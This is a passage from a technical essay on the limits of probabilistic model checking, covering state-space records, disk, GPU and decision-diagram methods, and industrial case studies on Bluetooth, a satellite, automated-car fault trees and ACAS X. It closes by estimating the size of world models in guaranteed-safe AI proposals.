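Adding parallel parts, by contrast, mostly makes the partitions larger. When the Ethernet model went from three nodes to four, with the same limit on the collision count, it grew from 1.5 million to 133.3 million states. The number of partitions rose only from 12 to 16, while the largest grew from 0.4 million to 33 million states. A rule that splits the states more finely would help for a while, but each new node would again multiply the size of every partition.

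A later technique avoids copying the states for each moment in time. *An Overview of Modest Models and Tools for Real Stochastic Timed Systems* (Hartmanns, 2022) describes a model of four connected routers on a computer chip, for which mcsta computed the probability of electrical noise within a given number of clock cycles. The tool kept the count of clock cycles out of the states and computed the probabilities for one time limit after another on the same states. This worked for any number of cycles when data arrived in bursts. Steady arrivals filled the buffers and made the full model too large, so the tool had to store the time in the states and got to 30 cycles. With the newer technique, 141.5 million states might be enough to check the retransmission protocol against any deadline.

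### Extrapolating to larger models

The table shows how much time and disk space larger models would need, assuming that both grow in proportion to the number of states and that the laptop needs 8 hours and 30 GB for 3.57 billion states.

| States | Disk space | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 3.57 × 10^9 | 30 GB | 8 hours |
| 10^12 | 8 TB | 93 days |
| 10^15 | 8 PB (8,000 TB) | 255 years |
| 10^20 | 840 million TB | 25 million years |

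The published timings support the assumption reasonably well for this protocol. Going from 64 frames to 128 doubled the number of states and slightly more than doubled the total time. The growth isn't smooth, though. Value iteration took 61 minutes on a version with 716 million states and only 38 minutes on the largest. For the consensus protocol, the assumption would be badly wrong. The version with 168 million states has 2.8 times as many states as the smallest, but value iteration took 6.3 times as long. The estimates in the table therefore apply to models whose partitions have a good order and stay small.

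Better hardware would shorten these times. A trillion states would fit on one large hard disk, and most of the 93 days would go into exploration, which can run in parallel. If exploration sped up ninefold, as it did with Momba's parallel engine, and the disk were fast enough, the job would take about 17 days. So a determined team with one good machine could probably check a model with 10^12 states, provided the model has the right structure.

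With the same speedup, the machine would still take 47 years to check a model with 10^15 states. A data centre could store 8 PB, and a thousand machines could in principle share the work, but some would have to wait for others because a partition's values aren't final until those of the partitions it leads to are. In the earlier example of parallel parts with ten states each, the laptop's record corresponds to between nine and ten parts, and a data centre would raise that to fifteen.

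### Clusters and graphics processors

Researchers had spread Markov models over several computers' disks well before 2015. In *Distributed Disk-based Solution Techniques for Large Markov Models*, Knottenbelt and Harrison (1999) solved Markov chains from disk on a parallel computer. Like PRISM's mixed engine, the method in *A Symbolic Out-of-Core Solution Method for Markov Models* (2002) stores the transitions in a decision diagram, but it moves the list of values from memory to disk. In *Distributed disk-based algorithms for model checking very large Markov chains*, Bell and Haverkort (2006) report work done largely between 1999 and 2003, in which they solved continuous-time Markov chains with several hundred million states on a cluster of 26 dual-processor workstations. A single laptop later solved a model with several times as many states, and that model included choices, which theirs did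 not.

The record for listing every state of an MDP seems not to have been broken since. In 2022, Hartmanns, who develops mcsta, still called its disk-based approach unique. Newer projects have mostly focused on speed, and their models are smaller.

Gargiani, Sieber and colleagues (2025), in *Inside madupite*, present a solver that spreads an MDP over the memory of a computing cluster. They say it can handle millions of states. It minimises expected costs that count for less the later they occur, so it doesn't directly compute the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state. Their main test model had only 100,000 states, but it was much larger than that suggests, with 100 actions in each state and 1.5 billion non-zero transition probabilities. On this model, they estimated that 95% of the program's work could run in parallel. The remaining 5% limits the speedup to a factor of about 20, however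 many processors the cluster has, so the main benefit of a cluster is its memory.

Graphics processors (GPUs), by contrast, calculate very fast but usually have less memory than the computer they sit in. *Towards End-to-End GPU Acceleration of PCTL Model Checking* (2025) presents what it calls the first probabilistic model checker to run every step on a GPU, with all the relevant data in the GPU's memory. *IntervalMDP.jl* (2024) is a tool for MDPs whose transition probabilities are known only as ranges. On its largest test model, with tens of millions of transition probabilities, a GPU with 6 GB of memory took 30 seconds, compared with 1,235 seconds for PRISM. Memory was the usual bottleneck for such tools, and the GPU's smaller memory made it worse.

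*Tensor Probabilistic Model Checking of Finite-Horizon Markov Chains (Extended Version)* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes Tessa, the most recent of these tools. Tessa is designed for Markov chains in which each state can lead to many others, and it computes the probability of reaching a goal within a fixed number of steps. It stores the probability of being in each state in one large array and turns the transition rules into operations on that array, so it never has to store the transitions. On three benchmarks, Tessa was over 100 times as fast as the next fastest tool on the hardest instance that any other tool could solve. These instances were small compared with the models checked from disk. One was a model of ten queues with room for three tasks each, which has at most 4^10 states, or about a million.

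Tessa's running time still grows exponentially with the number of parts. The GPU that Li and colleagues used has 11 GB of memory, enough for at most 1.4 billion values of 8 bytes each. In their introductory example, a group of professors answers a scheduling poll, and each professor is away, filling in the poll or done. Twenty professors have 3^20 joint states, or 3.49 billion, almost as many as the retransmission protocol has. An array with one 8-byte value per state would need 28 GB.

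Li and colleagues consider it unlikely that any tool on a classical computer can avoid this exponential growth. But their own example can avoid it in the same way as the twenty independent machines described earlier. The professors don't influence one another and stay done once they finish, so multiplying their twenty separate probabilities gives the answer.

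## The Bluetooth device discovery study: more than ten billion states in a decision diagram

The professors' shortcut would not work for two devices trying to find each other by radio, because success depends on what both are doing at the same moment. In *A Formal Analysis of Bluetooth Device Discovery*, Duflot, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2006) used PRISM to calculate how long two Bluetooth devices take to find each other. Some of their Markov chains had 56 billion states, about sixteen times as many as the model checked from disk, and their computer had 1 GB of memory.

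### How two Bluetooth devices find each other

Bluetooth devices keep time in slots of 312.5 microseconds. A device looking for others, here called the sender, broadcasts short messages on 32 agreed radio frequencies. It sends on two frequencies in two consecutive slots, listens for replies on the same two frequencies in the next two slots, and moves on to the next pair. At any time it uses only 16 of the 32 frequencies, which it covers in 32 slots, or 10 milliseconds. The set of 16 changes every 1.28 seconds, alternately by one frequency and by nearly all of them.

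The receiver, the device waiting to be found, sleeps most of the time to save power. It wakes every 0.64 seconds and listens on one frequency for 36 slots, long enough for the sender to go through its whole set. Every 1.28 seconds it moves to the next frequency. When it hears a message, it replies two slots later on the same frequency. Two receivers that answer the same message jam each other, so after replying, each one draws a random number from 0 to 127 and waits twice that many slots before it listens again.

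### What the model includes and leaves out

Duflot and colleagues modelled one sender and one receiver as a Markov chain. The random wait is the only chance event, and the model contains no choices. They left out collisions between several receivers, radio interference, clock drift and the connection step that follows discovery. They also assumed that the sender is already broadcasting when the receiver first listens.

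The receiver may start at any point in the sender's cycle, and its own clock may show any time, which gives 2^34 (17,179,869,184) initial states. PRISM computes a result for every state of a model, so a single calculation can cover all of them. But the full model was too large for the computer, a Pentium 4. Duflot and colleagues split it into 32 models, one for each frequency on which the receiver might start, with about 537 million initial states each.

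They also simplified the model by hand. While the receiver sleeps, nothing random happens for 2,012 slots, so they replaced those 2,012 steps with one step that counts as 2,012 slots. If the current state already determines that the receiver will hear nothing in its next listening period, the step skips that period too. In one experiment, these changes and a smaller one reduced the model from 941 billion states to 3.4 billion, and the calculation from over 15 hours to 2 seconds, without changing the result.

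The first of these simplifications relies on having only one receiver, because with two, one could be awake while the other sleeps. More general methods had failed. Dividing all durations by the same factor doesn't work, because the protocol mixes waits of thousands of slots with actions that take a single slot. The programs then available for merging bisimilar states could not handle a model of this size.

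### How a decision diagram stores the model

A decision diagram branches on each digit of a state in turn. Suppose a system has 21 on/off switches. The set of states with an even number of switches on has 2^20 members, about a million. To test whether a state is in this set, the diagram only has to track whether the number of switches on so far is even or odd. It needs one node for the first switch and two for each later switch, 41 in total. For n + 1 switches, the set has 2^n members and the diagram has 2n + 1 nodes.

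Now suppose a coin toss decides whether each of the 2^21 combinations belongs to the set. This set also has about a million members, but its diagram is hard to compress. Almost every one of the 65,536 settings of the first 16 switches leaves a different pattern of coin tosses for the other five, so almost every one needs its own node. The whole diagram has about 190,000 nodes. At 20 bytes per node, the figure implied by PRISM's published sizes, it takes 3.8 MB. A plain table with one bit for each combination would take 0.26 MB.

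The diagram stores a Markov chain by branching on the digits of the current state and the next state, and each path ends at the probability of moving from one to the other. The Bluetooth model suits this method because its only nonzero probabilities are 1 and 1/128, and because most of its variables are counters that advance together. The table shows the average size of the 32 models, from the PRISM website, and the time Duflot and colleagues report for each model.

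| Sender waits for | States | Nodes | Diagram size | Time to build | Time to calculate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reply | 3,440,187,794 | 13,713 | 268 KB | under 1 minute | 1–2 seconds |
| Two replies | 56,341,202,369 | 1,807,868 | 35 MB | 80 minutes | 165 minutes |

For two replies, storing one 8-byte value per state in an ordinary list would take 450 GB. Running all 32 models one after another would take about five and a half days.

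Going from one reply to two multiplied the number of states by 16, the number of nodes by 132 and the calculation time by at least 5,000. The extra time probably comes from the results, which PRISM also stores in a diagram. With one reply, no random wait comes before the end, so each result is a whole number of slots. The results fall into five groups, each about 36 slots wide, so the 17 billion initial states share fewer than 200 different values. With two replies, each result is an average over the 128 possible random waits, so there are many more different values, and each needs its own end point in the diagram.

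### What the calculation showed about Bluetooth

The sender receives its first reply after at least 2 slots (0.6 milliseconds) and at most 8,229 slots (2.57 seconds). PRISM lists the 860,160 initial states (one in 20,000) that lead to the longest time. From these states, the receiver misses the sender four times in a row. This can happen if the receiver moves to a new frequency just when the sender's set no longer contains it.

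If all initial states are equally likely, the probability that the receiver hears the sender the first time it listens is 0.5003. This is plausible, since the sender uses half of the frequencies at a time. In version 1.1 of Bluetooth, the receiver answered only every second message it heard, and the corresponding probability was 0.2503. The designers changed this rule in version 1.2 to speed up discovery, and the calculation confirms that the change did so.

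The expected time for two replies ranges from 0.046 to 5.18 seconds, depending on the initial state. Only 518 of the 17 billion initial states have the longest expected time. A simulation with a million random initial states would have about a 3% chance of including one of them, although it might well find others that are nearly as bad.

Duflot and colleagues also tested the simplifying assumption that the times to the two replies are independent. They are not, because a receiver that sleeps before its first reply is less likely to sleep before its second, but the error is small. The probability that the receiver sends both replies without sleeping is 0.461, and assuming independence gives 0.455.

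They obtained some results for up to five replies by splitting the initial states more finely, but this took so many calculations that they could not cover all the initial states.

### The claim about 73,000 states

This success depends heavily on the model's regularity. Neupane, Myers and colleagues (2019) write in *STAMINA* that symbolic model checkers can run out of memory on a typical continuous-time Markov chain with as few as 73,000 states. They attribute this to the many distinct rates in such models, which make the decision diagrams that store the results inefficient. They cite Parker's *Implementation of Symbolic Model Checking for Probabilistic Systems* (2002), the doctoral thesis of one of PRISM's developers.

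On a 440 MHz computer with 512 MB of memory, Parker compared an engine that stores everything in decision diagrams with one that stores everything in ordinary lists. The table shows some of his results, with the average time per round of the calculation.

| Model | States | Diagrams (seconds per round) | Lists (seconds per round) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin protocol, 10 processes | 7,598,460,928 | 9.79 | out of memory |
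| Two queues in a row | 98,021,001 | 0.61 | out of memory |
| Retransmission protocol | 137,505 | 1.53 | 0.04 |
| Polling system, 12 stations | 73,728 | out of memory | 0.05 |
| Polling system, 10 stations | 15,360 | 13.1 | 0.01 |
| Factory model | 4,600 | 2.22 | 0.002 |

The figure of 73,000 states is therefore correct, but it comes from one model, in which a server visits 12 stations in turn, on a computer with little memory. More memory would not have helped for long, because going from 8 stations to 10 multiplied the number of states by 5 and the time per round by 42. Continuous time did not cause the low limit, since the diagrams handled 98 million states for the two queues, which are also a continuous-time Markov chain.

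Parker found that the diagram of results is the one that outgrows the memory. In the factory model, the calculation soon gave each of the 4,600 states a different value, which is the worst possible case. In a model of the FireWire connection protocol with 220,733 states, the results never had more than five different values. Parker attributes such small numbers of values to the simple random choices in these protocols, which are often just coin tosses.

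The coin protocol belongs to the same family as the consensus model that was too slow to check from disk, and the retransmission protocol is a version of the one that set the disk record. The two methods therefore have almost opposite strengths, because decision diagrams depend on many states having equal values, while the disk method depends on well-ordered partitions.

A model's regularity can affect the size of its decision diagram more than its number of states does. Parker found that removing unreachable states from a model often makes its diagram slightly larger, because the remaining states form a less regular set.

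### Storing only a few states at a time

Hahn and Hartmanns (2020), in *Symblicit Exploration and Elimination for Probabilistic Model Checking*, use decision diagrams only for data that the diagrams compress well. Their method goes through the model twice. The first pass stores in a diagram which states it has visited and how many states lead to each one. These counts are small whole numbers that repeat often. The second pass stores states and transitions in ordinary lists, but once it has explored every state that leads to a given state, it deletes that state and redirects the incoming transitions to the state's successors.

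If the warehouse robot always creeps, it stays in the aisle with probability 0.8 and leaves for home or a crash with probability 0.1 each. The loop only delays the outcome, so the deletion step removes the loop, raises each exit probability to 0.5, and then deletes the aisle. The dock, which previously led to the aisle with probability 0.2, now leads directly to a crash with probability 0.1 and to home with probability 0.9. The crash probability is therefore 0.1, and because the method finds it without value iteration, it has no stopping error, only rounding errors.

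Hahn and Hartmanns tested the method on a laptop with 16 GB of memory. The table shows the largest instance of each of three of their models.

| Model | States | Most states held in lists | Peak memory | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical reaction | 1,000,000,001 | 5 | 25 MB | 5.2 hours |
| Retransmission protocol | 426,378,219 | 1,340 | 41 MB | 2.5 hours |
| Crowds, an anonymity protocol | 592,060 | 44,104 | 9.2 GB | 11 minutes |

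The chemical reaction is an ideal case for the method. Its state is essentially the number of sodium molecules, which goes up or down by one, so the method can delete each state almost immediately. The calculation also didn't need a billion states, because the long-run average number of sodium molecules is 24.012 with about a thousand states and 24.025 with a billion. In the Crowds protocol, states remain connected to many others for a long time, so the lists grow quickly. Hahn and Hartmanns suggest that exploring the states in a different order might help.

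The method saves memory but not time, since it still visits every state individually. At the speed it reached on the chemical reaction, one of the larger Bluetooth models would take about 12 days. PRISM's diagrams took just over four hours on a much older computer. Hahn and Hartmanns say the method also works for MDPs, but all their test models are Markov chains. In an MDP, deleting a state can multiply the options of the states before it, so the lists could grow much faster.

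### The largest reported state counts

The largest symbolic checks involve different kinds of question, so size alone doesn't show how impressive each one is. The table combines results from Parker's thesis and the Bluetooth study.

| Model | States | Question | Time to calculate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual exclusion, 10 processes | 4.7 × 10^13 | Is the probability 1? | 13 seconds |
| Bluetooth before simplification | 9.4 × 10^11 | What is the expected time? | over 15 hours |
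| Bluetooth, two replies | 5.6 × 10^10 | What is the expected time? | 165 minutes |
| Coin protocol, 10 processes | 7.6 × 10^9 | Is the probability 1? | 20 seconds |
| Coin protocol, 10 processes | 7.6 × 10^9 | What is the probability? | about 7 days |

The mutual exclusion algorithm uses random numbers to let processes take turns with a shared resource. Parker checked whether a desired event eventually happens with probability 1 under every fair policy, meaning roughly that no process has to wait forever for its turn. For this check, PRISM uses only which transitions are possible, not how likely they are. It searches the model using decision diagrams with two end points, yes and no, and the search took only four rounds here. Published claims for checks based on this kind of search go up to 10^30 states in seconds, though only for certain classes of system.

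Parker asked both kinds of question about the same 7.6 billion states of the coin protocol. Answering the yes-or-no question took 20 seconds. Computing a probability took 63,241 rounds averaging 9.79 seconds each, or about a week.

The Bluetooth model with 941 billion states is the largest in the table with a numerical answer. Its size after simplification matches that of the models for one reply, where the random wait comes too late to affect the result. The calculation therefore followed a fixed sequence of steps from each initial state. The largest model with a numerical answer that does involve chance is the Bluetooth model for two replies, which has 56 billion states and only one random draw that affects the result.

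A safety argument sometimes needs to answer only the easier question of whether the warehouse robot can ever crash under any policy, which depends on which states it can reach. Showing that the probability of a crash is at most one in a million requires a numerical value for each state, and the size of the diagrams then depends on how many different values there are.

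## Satellites, cars and aircraft: the size of models in industrial safety studies

Engineers who assess a real design rarely work with billions of states. Kwiatkowska and colleagues, who sorted about 400 publications on applications of PRISM for their 2025 survey, note that many of the studies they cover describe a system at a fairly high level, for example as messages between the parts of a network. The tools may be unable to handle more detail, or the engineers may not need it. Studies of a satellite, a car and an aircraft system give evidence for both explanations.

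### A satellite still in development

Esteve and colleagues (2012), in *Formal correctness, safety, dependability, and performance analysis of a satellite*, examined the design of a satellite platform, the part of a satellite that supplies its instruments with power, control and communications. The satellite was part of an ongoing European Space Agency mission, and the study ran alongside the ordinary software development. Engineers mostly validated such designs by manual review and inspection.

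Esteve and colleagues wrote the model in a formal dialect of AADL, a language for describing a system's hardware and software components and how they connect. They analysed it with COMPASS, a toolset that can use a single model to check whether the design behaves correctly, generate fault trees, list the effects of each failure and compute how well the system is likely to perform over time.

The model's discrete behaviour, meaning its operating modes and other quantities that change in jumps, had nearly 50 million states. This is the number of situations the design allows, and a tool did not necessarily compute a failure probability for each one. The model's size already strained the algorithms, leaving little room for more detail.

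The work exposed many inconsistencies in the early design documents. Finding them was arguably its most useful effect on the design, and probably depended little on the number of states, because a modeller who has to write one exact rule will notice when two documents disagree about it. COMPASS also generated fault trees, which engineers typically draw by hand, with 66 nodes.

Esteve and colleagues set out to capture the whole system-level design in one model. This largely fixed the level of detail, since a system-level design specifies components, their modes and their failures, but not every line of software. The design documents were the main standard for judging whether the model was faithful, because there was no finished satellite to compare it with yet.

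### Fault trees for an automated car

Ghadhab, Junges and colleagues (2019), in *Safety Analysis for Vehicle Guidance Systems with Dynamic Fault Trees*, studied the system that drives an automated car. Two of the five worked at BMW and three at RWTH Aachen University. The system observes the surroundings, plans a path, and controls the engine and brakes. If a component fails, the system must keep the car on a safe path for some time, perhaps ten seconds. ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for functional safety, puts the system in its strictest class, which allows at most 10^-8 residual hardware failures per hour.

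Ghadhab and colleagues compared eight scenarios, each pairing a safety concept with a hardware layout. In one concept, three copies of the system plan the path and a voter discards any single wrong result. In another, a simpler safety path runs alongside the main one and takes over if the main one fails. In the third, the fallback stays off until the car needs it.

For each scenario they built a dynamic fault tree, in which the order of failures can matter. Suppose a switch should pass control from the main path to the fallback when the main path fails. If the switch breaks first and the main path fails later, the car can use neither path. If the main path fails first, the switch passes control to the fallback and can then break without effect.

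Storm turned each tree into a continuous-time Markov chain in which every transition is the failure of a component. The computer had 8 GB of memory, and each run could take up to an hour. The table shows four of the eight scenarios. Basic events are the individual failures at the bottom of each tree.

| Scenario | Basic events | States | Time to build the chain | Time to compute the failure probability |
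|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety path, all on one main computer | 58 | 193 | 0.02 seconds | under 0.01 seconds |
| Three copies and a voter | 76 | 5,377 | 0.52 seconds | 0.03 seconds |
| Safety path, five main computers | 96 | 109,369 | 12 seconds | 1 second |
| Safety path, eight main computers | 114 | 5,179,105 | 34 minutes | 83 seconds |

Each of the 114 basic events may or may not have happened, which gives 2^114 combinations, or about 2 × 10^34, before counting the orders in which the events can happen. The chain has only 5.2 million states. Many combinations never arise, because the calculation can stop as soon as the whole system has failed. Storm also simplifies the tree beforehand and treats identical sensors as interchangeable. Eight sensors, each working or failed, have 256 combinations, but only nine if all that matters is how many have failed. Storm makes these reductions automatically,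 and they don't change the result.

Ghadhab and colleagues made one reduction by assuming that the hardware always recovers from a temporary fault, for example by restarting, and that no other fault happens in the meantime. A temporary fault then either brings down the whole system at once or has no lasting effect, so it adds no states to the model. This matters because temporary faults are ten times as frequent as permanent ones in the main computers. The assumption is plausible because temporary faults are brief, but they list a more rigorous treatment as future work.

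Answering the main question did not require even 5.2 million states. Storm can build part of the chain and compute lower and upper bounds on the failure probability. For the lower bound, it assumes that the system never fails after leaving the explored part, and for the upper bound, that the system fails as soon as it leaves. With 206,410 states, 4% of the total, the result was accurate to within 1% after 12 seconds.

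The failure rates were much less precise than that. Ghadhab and colleagues chose them for illustration and warn against drawing conclusions about BMW's cars. With these rates, the average probability of failure per hour was between 10^-6 and 6 × 10^-6 in all eight scenarios, at least a hundred times the limit of the strictest class. Some of this comes from the actuators, which operate parts such as the brakes. In the smaller scenarios the car has four, all of which must work, and each fails at a rate of 10^-7 per hour. Together they contribute 4 × 10^-7, which alone is 40 times the limit, and a more detailed Markov chain would not change that.

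The study shows how engineers can compare many designs quickly, though it did not aim to recommend one. Running the safety path in an encoded form that detects 99.9% of faults improved reliability only marginally, because encoding also puts a heavier load on the hardware. Ghadhab and colleagues represented this load by raising the failure rates tenfold. When they varied how many faults the safety mechanisms detect, better detection hardly reduced the failure probability of the design with a switched-off fallback.

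Whether the trees describe the car correctly depends on the engineers who draw them. Ghadhab and colleagues built the upper layers by hand, partly because block diagrams of a system contain unstated assumptions that a person can spot and a translation program may miss. A safety engineer can read a tree of 300 elements, but Ghadhab and colleagues point out that a Markov chain written directly from the system description would usually be too large for anyone to check. Keeping the description small therefore helps make it accurate as well as reducing computing time.

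### An aircraft warning system derived from a model

Large passenger aircraft carry a system called TCAS, which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. According to *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic* (2010), a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, experts wrote its rules by hand over many years, and nobody can now justify some of them. TCAS's successor, ACAS X, gets its rules from a model. Engineers at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory modelled an encounter between two aircraft as an MDP and set penalties for near misses, alerts and changes of advice. A program then computed the expected penalty for each piece of advice in every state. The aircraft carries these values in a look-up table, and ACAS X gives the advice with the lowest expected penalty.

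Von Essen and Giannakopoulou, at NASA's Ames Research Center, rebuilt the model and checked it in *Analyzing the Next Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2014). The designers had kept only the vertical motion and replaced the horizontal approach with a countdown of 40 one-second steps. The countdown ends when the aircraft meet horizontally, either at the same height or with one directly above the other. A state consists of the countdown, the height difference, the climb rates of both aircraft, the latest advice and whether the pilot is following it.

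The height difference and the two climb rates are continuous, so the designers placed each on a grid of 21 values, in steps of 100 feet for height and 250 feet per minute for climb rates. The seven possible pieces of advice, including "clear of conflict", combine with the pilot's response in 13 ways. The model therefore has 40 × 21 × 21 × 21 × 13 = 4,815,720 states.

A near miss means that the height difference is at most 100 feet when the countdown ends, which is the size of a single grid step. When the aircraft end up between two grid points, the model splits the probability between those points. A height difference of 40 feet, for example, becomes 0 feet with probability 0.6 and 100 feet with probability 0.4. This keeps the average correct, but the aircraft move more randomly than they would under the original equations.

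Von Essen and Giannakopoulou first tried existing tools. They wrote a simplified version of the model for PRISM, which loaded it as a decision diagram, but they gave up after PRISM had spent ten minutes converting the diagram for its mixed engine. They also needed to load a finished look-up table and split probabilities between grid points, which the tools could not do, so they wrote their own program.

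This program uses the same kind of ordering that made the 3.57-billion-state model tractable on a laptop. The values for one second of the countdown depend only on those for the next second, so the program can discard the rest. It also recomputes transitions as needed instead of storing them. On the finest grid, with 101 values for each climb rate and 201 for the height difference, their formula gives 1.07 billion states. If each value takes 8 bytes, the values for one second need only about 213 MB.

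### What a finer grid changes

Von Essen and Giannakopoulou also simulated the original equations, which require no grid, and compared the results with the model's. They did this for the designers' controller and for a new one they had derived on a finer grid with newly chosen costs. The table shows the probability of a near miss, averaged over starting positions that make a collision likely. The simulation results are 95% confidence intervals.

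| Method | States | Designers' controller | New controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with 41 values per quantity | 36 million | 4.85 × 10^-4 | 4.19 × 10^-4 |
| Finest grid | 1.07 billion | 2.90 × 10^-4 | 2.31 × 10^-4 |
| Simulation without a grid | – | 2.48 to 2.58 × 10^-4 | 2.06 to 2.16 × 10^-4 |

For the designers' controller, the model with 36 million states overestimated the risk almost twofold, and the one with 1.07 billion overestimated it by about 15%. Von Essen and Giannakopoulou take this as a sign that a coarse grid gives a cautious estimate, but they note that this is not guaranteed.

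A finer grid for the height difference helped much more than a finer grid for the climb rates, so von Essen and Giannakopoulou recommended refining the height first if the table has to stay small. They also found that the designers' costs do not carry over to a finer grid. With the same costs, finer grids produced controllers that gave fewer alerts and had a better total score, but allowed more near misses.

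Comparisons between controllers can also change with the grid. On the grid with 41 values, the new controller was better than the designers' controller by every measure. On the finest grid, it still had fewer near misses but gave slightly more alerts. Von Essen and Giannakopoulou therefore advise using simulation for the final comparison. Simulation was also limited, because the look-up tables for controllers with more than 41 values for every quantity did not fit in memory.

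### What no grid can check

The simulation tested the grid but not the equations, because both methods use the same description of pilots and aircraft. In this description, a pilot who receives a new instruction to climb or descend starts following it with probability 1/6 in each second, or 1/5 for the strongest instructions. The other aircraft changes its climb rate at random and does not react to danger.

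The result depends mainly on how quickly the pilot is assumed to react. The highest near-miss probability from any starting state was 6.92 × 10^-4. When von Essen and Giannakopoulou assumed that the pilot always reacts immediately, it fell to 2.30 × 10^-8, about 30,000 times lower. An error in the assumed reaction time could therefore easily matter more than the 15% error that remained on the finest grid.

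The exhaustive calculation also found situations that a designer might overlook. In one, ACAS X gives no advice although a near miss is imminent, with both aircraft flying level, less than 100 feet between them and about 12 seconds or less to go. Von Essen and Giannakopoulou trace this to the costs. Model checking showed that the probability of this happening is at most 0.3% from any starting state. The most likely near miss with an attentive pilot requires the other aircraft to climb faster and then slow its climb at exactly the wrong moment.

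Lincoln Laboratory tested ACAS X on recorded radar data, which provides some evidence about real encounters. Certification covers the look-up table and tests the model only indirectly, by comparing the system's performance with TCAS's. Von Essen and Giannakopoulou analyzed an earlier version of ACAS X because they did not have access to the current one.

Other researchers have checked the system with different models. *Probabilistic model checking of the next-generation airborne collision avoidance system* (2016) describes how to compute the most likely sequences of states that lead to a given event, again in a Markov chain of aircraft flight and ACAS X. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) used a model with continuous motion, which needs no grid, to work out the relative positions and speeds for which the advice is safe. This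 result also rests on assumptions about how the aircraft behave. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, in *Formally Verified Next-generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, point out that earlier analyses severely restricted the other aircraft's manoeuvres, which limits what those analyses guarantee about real flights.

### Evidence that the tools set the limit

The clearest case of engineers having to simplify a model to suit a tool comes from hardware. Hartmanns describes a model of four connected routers on a computer chip that originally represented the routers and their buffers in full detail. For this version, the disk-based checker mcsta could handle no more than four clock cycles. To get further, the modellers kept only the facts about the buffers that affect later steps. They postponed each random draw until the model first uses the outcome, and they replaced the contents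 of buffers with the number of waiting packets.

For example, a buffer that holds up to four packets, each bound for one of three other routers, has 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121 possible contents but only five possible lengths. Four such buffers have 214 million combinations of contents but only 625 combinations of lengths. The results described earlier, including the 30 cycles for data that arrived steadily, were possible only with these changes. Storm's decision diagrams did not help, possibly because the model is less regular than it seems or because the variables were in an unfavourable order.

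The other studies also ran into limits. The satellite model was hard for its algorithms to analyse, and PRISM could not analyse the collision-avoidance model in the time von Essen and Giannakopoulou allowed. For the largest car scenario, the slowest measure took 50 minutes to compute, close to the one-hour limit, so the analysis of a somewhat larger design would probably have timed out.

Published studies also probably understate the problem, because the models in them are mostly those that someone managed to make small enough to verify. An engineer whose verification run never finished has little to publish, and one who expects this may choose another method.

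### Evidence that engineers choose the level of detail

In the car study, however, six of the eight scenarios had fewer than 6,000 states, although Storm could have handled millions on the same computer. Ghadhab and colleagues wanted to compare architectures, and ISO 26262 calls for measures that are "precise enough to differentiate between different architectures". Extra detail that affected every design equally would have made the models larger without helping the comparison.

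The designers of ACAS X may also have had a reason to keep the grid coarse, because the aircraft has to carry the resulting table. Von Essen and Giannakopoulou's program handled more than 200 times as many states by keeping one second at a time in memory. Their model had 1.07 billion states, which is within a factor of four of the record from disk. A general-purpose tool failed on a version with a few million states, more because of its method than because of the number of states.

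Adding states also brought diminishing returns. In simulation, controllers improved as the height grid became finer, until it had 61 values for the height difference, and then stopped improving. This resembles the chemical reaction model, where a billion states gave almost the same result as a thousand. In the car study, 4% of the states were enough for an error of 1%.

A limit on the number of states is more serious when engineers need to add quantities to a model than when they only want to make the existing ones more precise. ACAS X handles encounters with several aircraft, but the model covers only two. Including a third aircraft that arrives at the same moment as the second would add another height difference and another climb rate. On the designers' grid, this would multiply the number of states by 21 × 21 = 441, to 2.1 billion. The values for each second of the countdown would take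 425 MB, which fits on a laptop. A fourth aircraft would raise this to 187 GB. On the finest grid, even three aircraft would require more than 4 TB for each second.

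## How large the world models in guaranteed-safe AI proposals would be

The collision-avoidance model covers two aircraft and little else. Advocates of guaranteed-safe AI want world models of power grids, road traffic and parts of human biology, but they do not specify in their proposals how many states such models would have. Comparing them with the models that tools have checked therefore requires estimates, which depend heavily on how much of the world a guarantee has to cover.

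### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues sort world models into six levels, according to how much safety each would provide if it worked. Some levels use probabilistic causal models. These describe which quantities influence which others, and with what probabilities. The last column of the table shows what "number of states" would mean at each level.

| Level | World model | What there would be to count |
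|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions about the world stay implicit in the training data | Nothing |
| 1 | A trained simulator that works as a black box | The internal states of the simulator |
| 2 | A learned distribution over causal models, tested against models that people have made | The states of many models, each with its own weight |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | The states of a model whose description people can read |
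| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound abstractions of physical laws | The states of the abstraction, not of the physics |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | Nothing |

A sound abstraction is a simpler model that allows for everything the detailed one can do, and possibly more. Level 5 suits properties that depend on nothing outside the system. For example, proving that a program always sorts its list correctly doesn't require a model of the program's surroundings.

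Level 3 requires an audit, which limits the length of the model's description but not its number of states. For example, one page is enough to describe the earlier system of twenty machines, which has up to 10^20 joint states.

Dalrymple and colleagues write that a world model need not be complete, and that how much detail it needs depends on the specification and on where the system operates. They note that a more abstract model can be easier to verify but may predict less accurately. A single system can also use a strong model of its sensors and a weaker one of the people around it.

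To keep the model small, they suggest that it allow a whole set of human behaviours instead of predicting what a person will do. The verifier then has to show that the system is safe for each behaviour in the set. Suppose someone walks around the robot's warehouse, which has 100 squares. If the model lets this person step to any neighbouring square at any time, it only has to store the person's position, which multiplies the number of states by at most 100. Modelling what the person has noticed and wants to do would multiply the number of states by much more. However, the small model also allows the person to walk into the robot deliberately, so the computed crash probability may be too high to be useful.

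Dalrymple and colleagues rate verifiers on a separate scale from 0 to 10, and consider at least Level 8 necessary for strong guarantees. At Level 9, the verifier provides a sound upper bound on the probability of failure. Interval iteration computes such a bound for an MDP. Level 8 requires only testing the system and knowing, at any moment, how much of the state space the tests have covered.

They also give a rule for errors in the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε in each of n steps, a policy that provably meets the specification in the model meets it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. A controller that acts once a second takes 86,400 steps a day, so a 99% guarantee for one day requires ε to be below about 1.2 × 10^-7. For one minute, 1.7 × 10^-4 is enough. A long guarantee can therefore fail because the model is slightly wrong, even if the verifier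 can handle any number of states.

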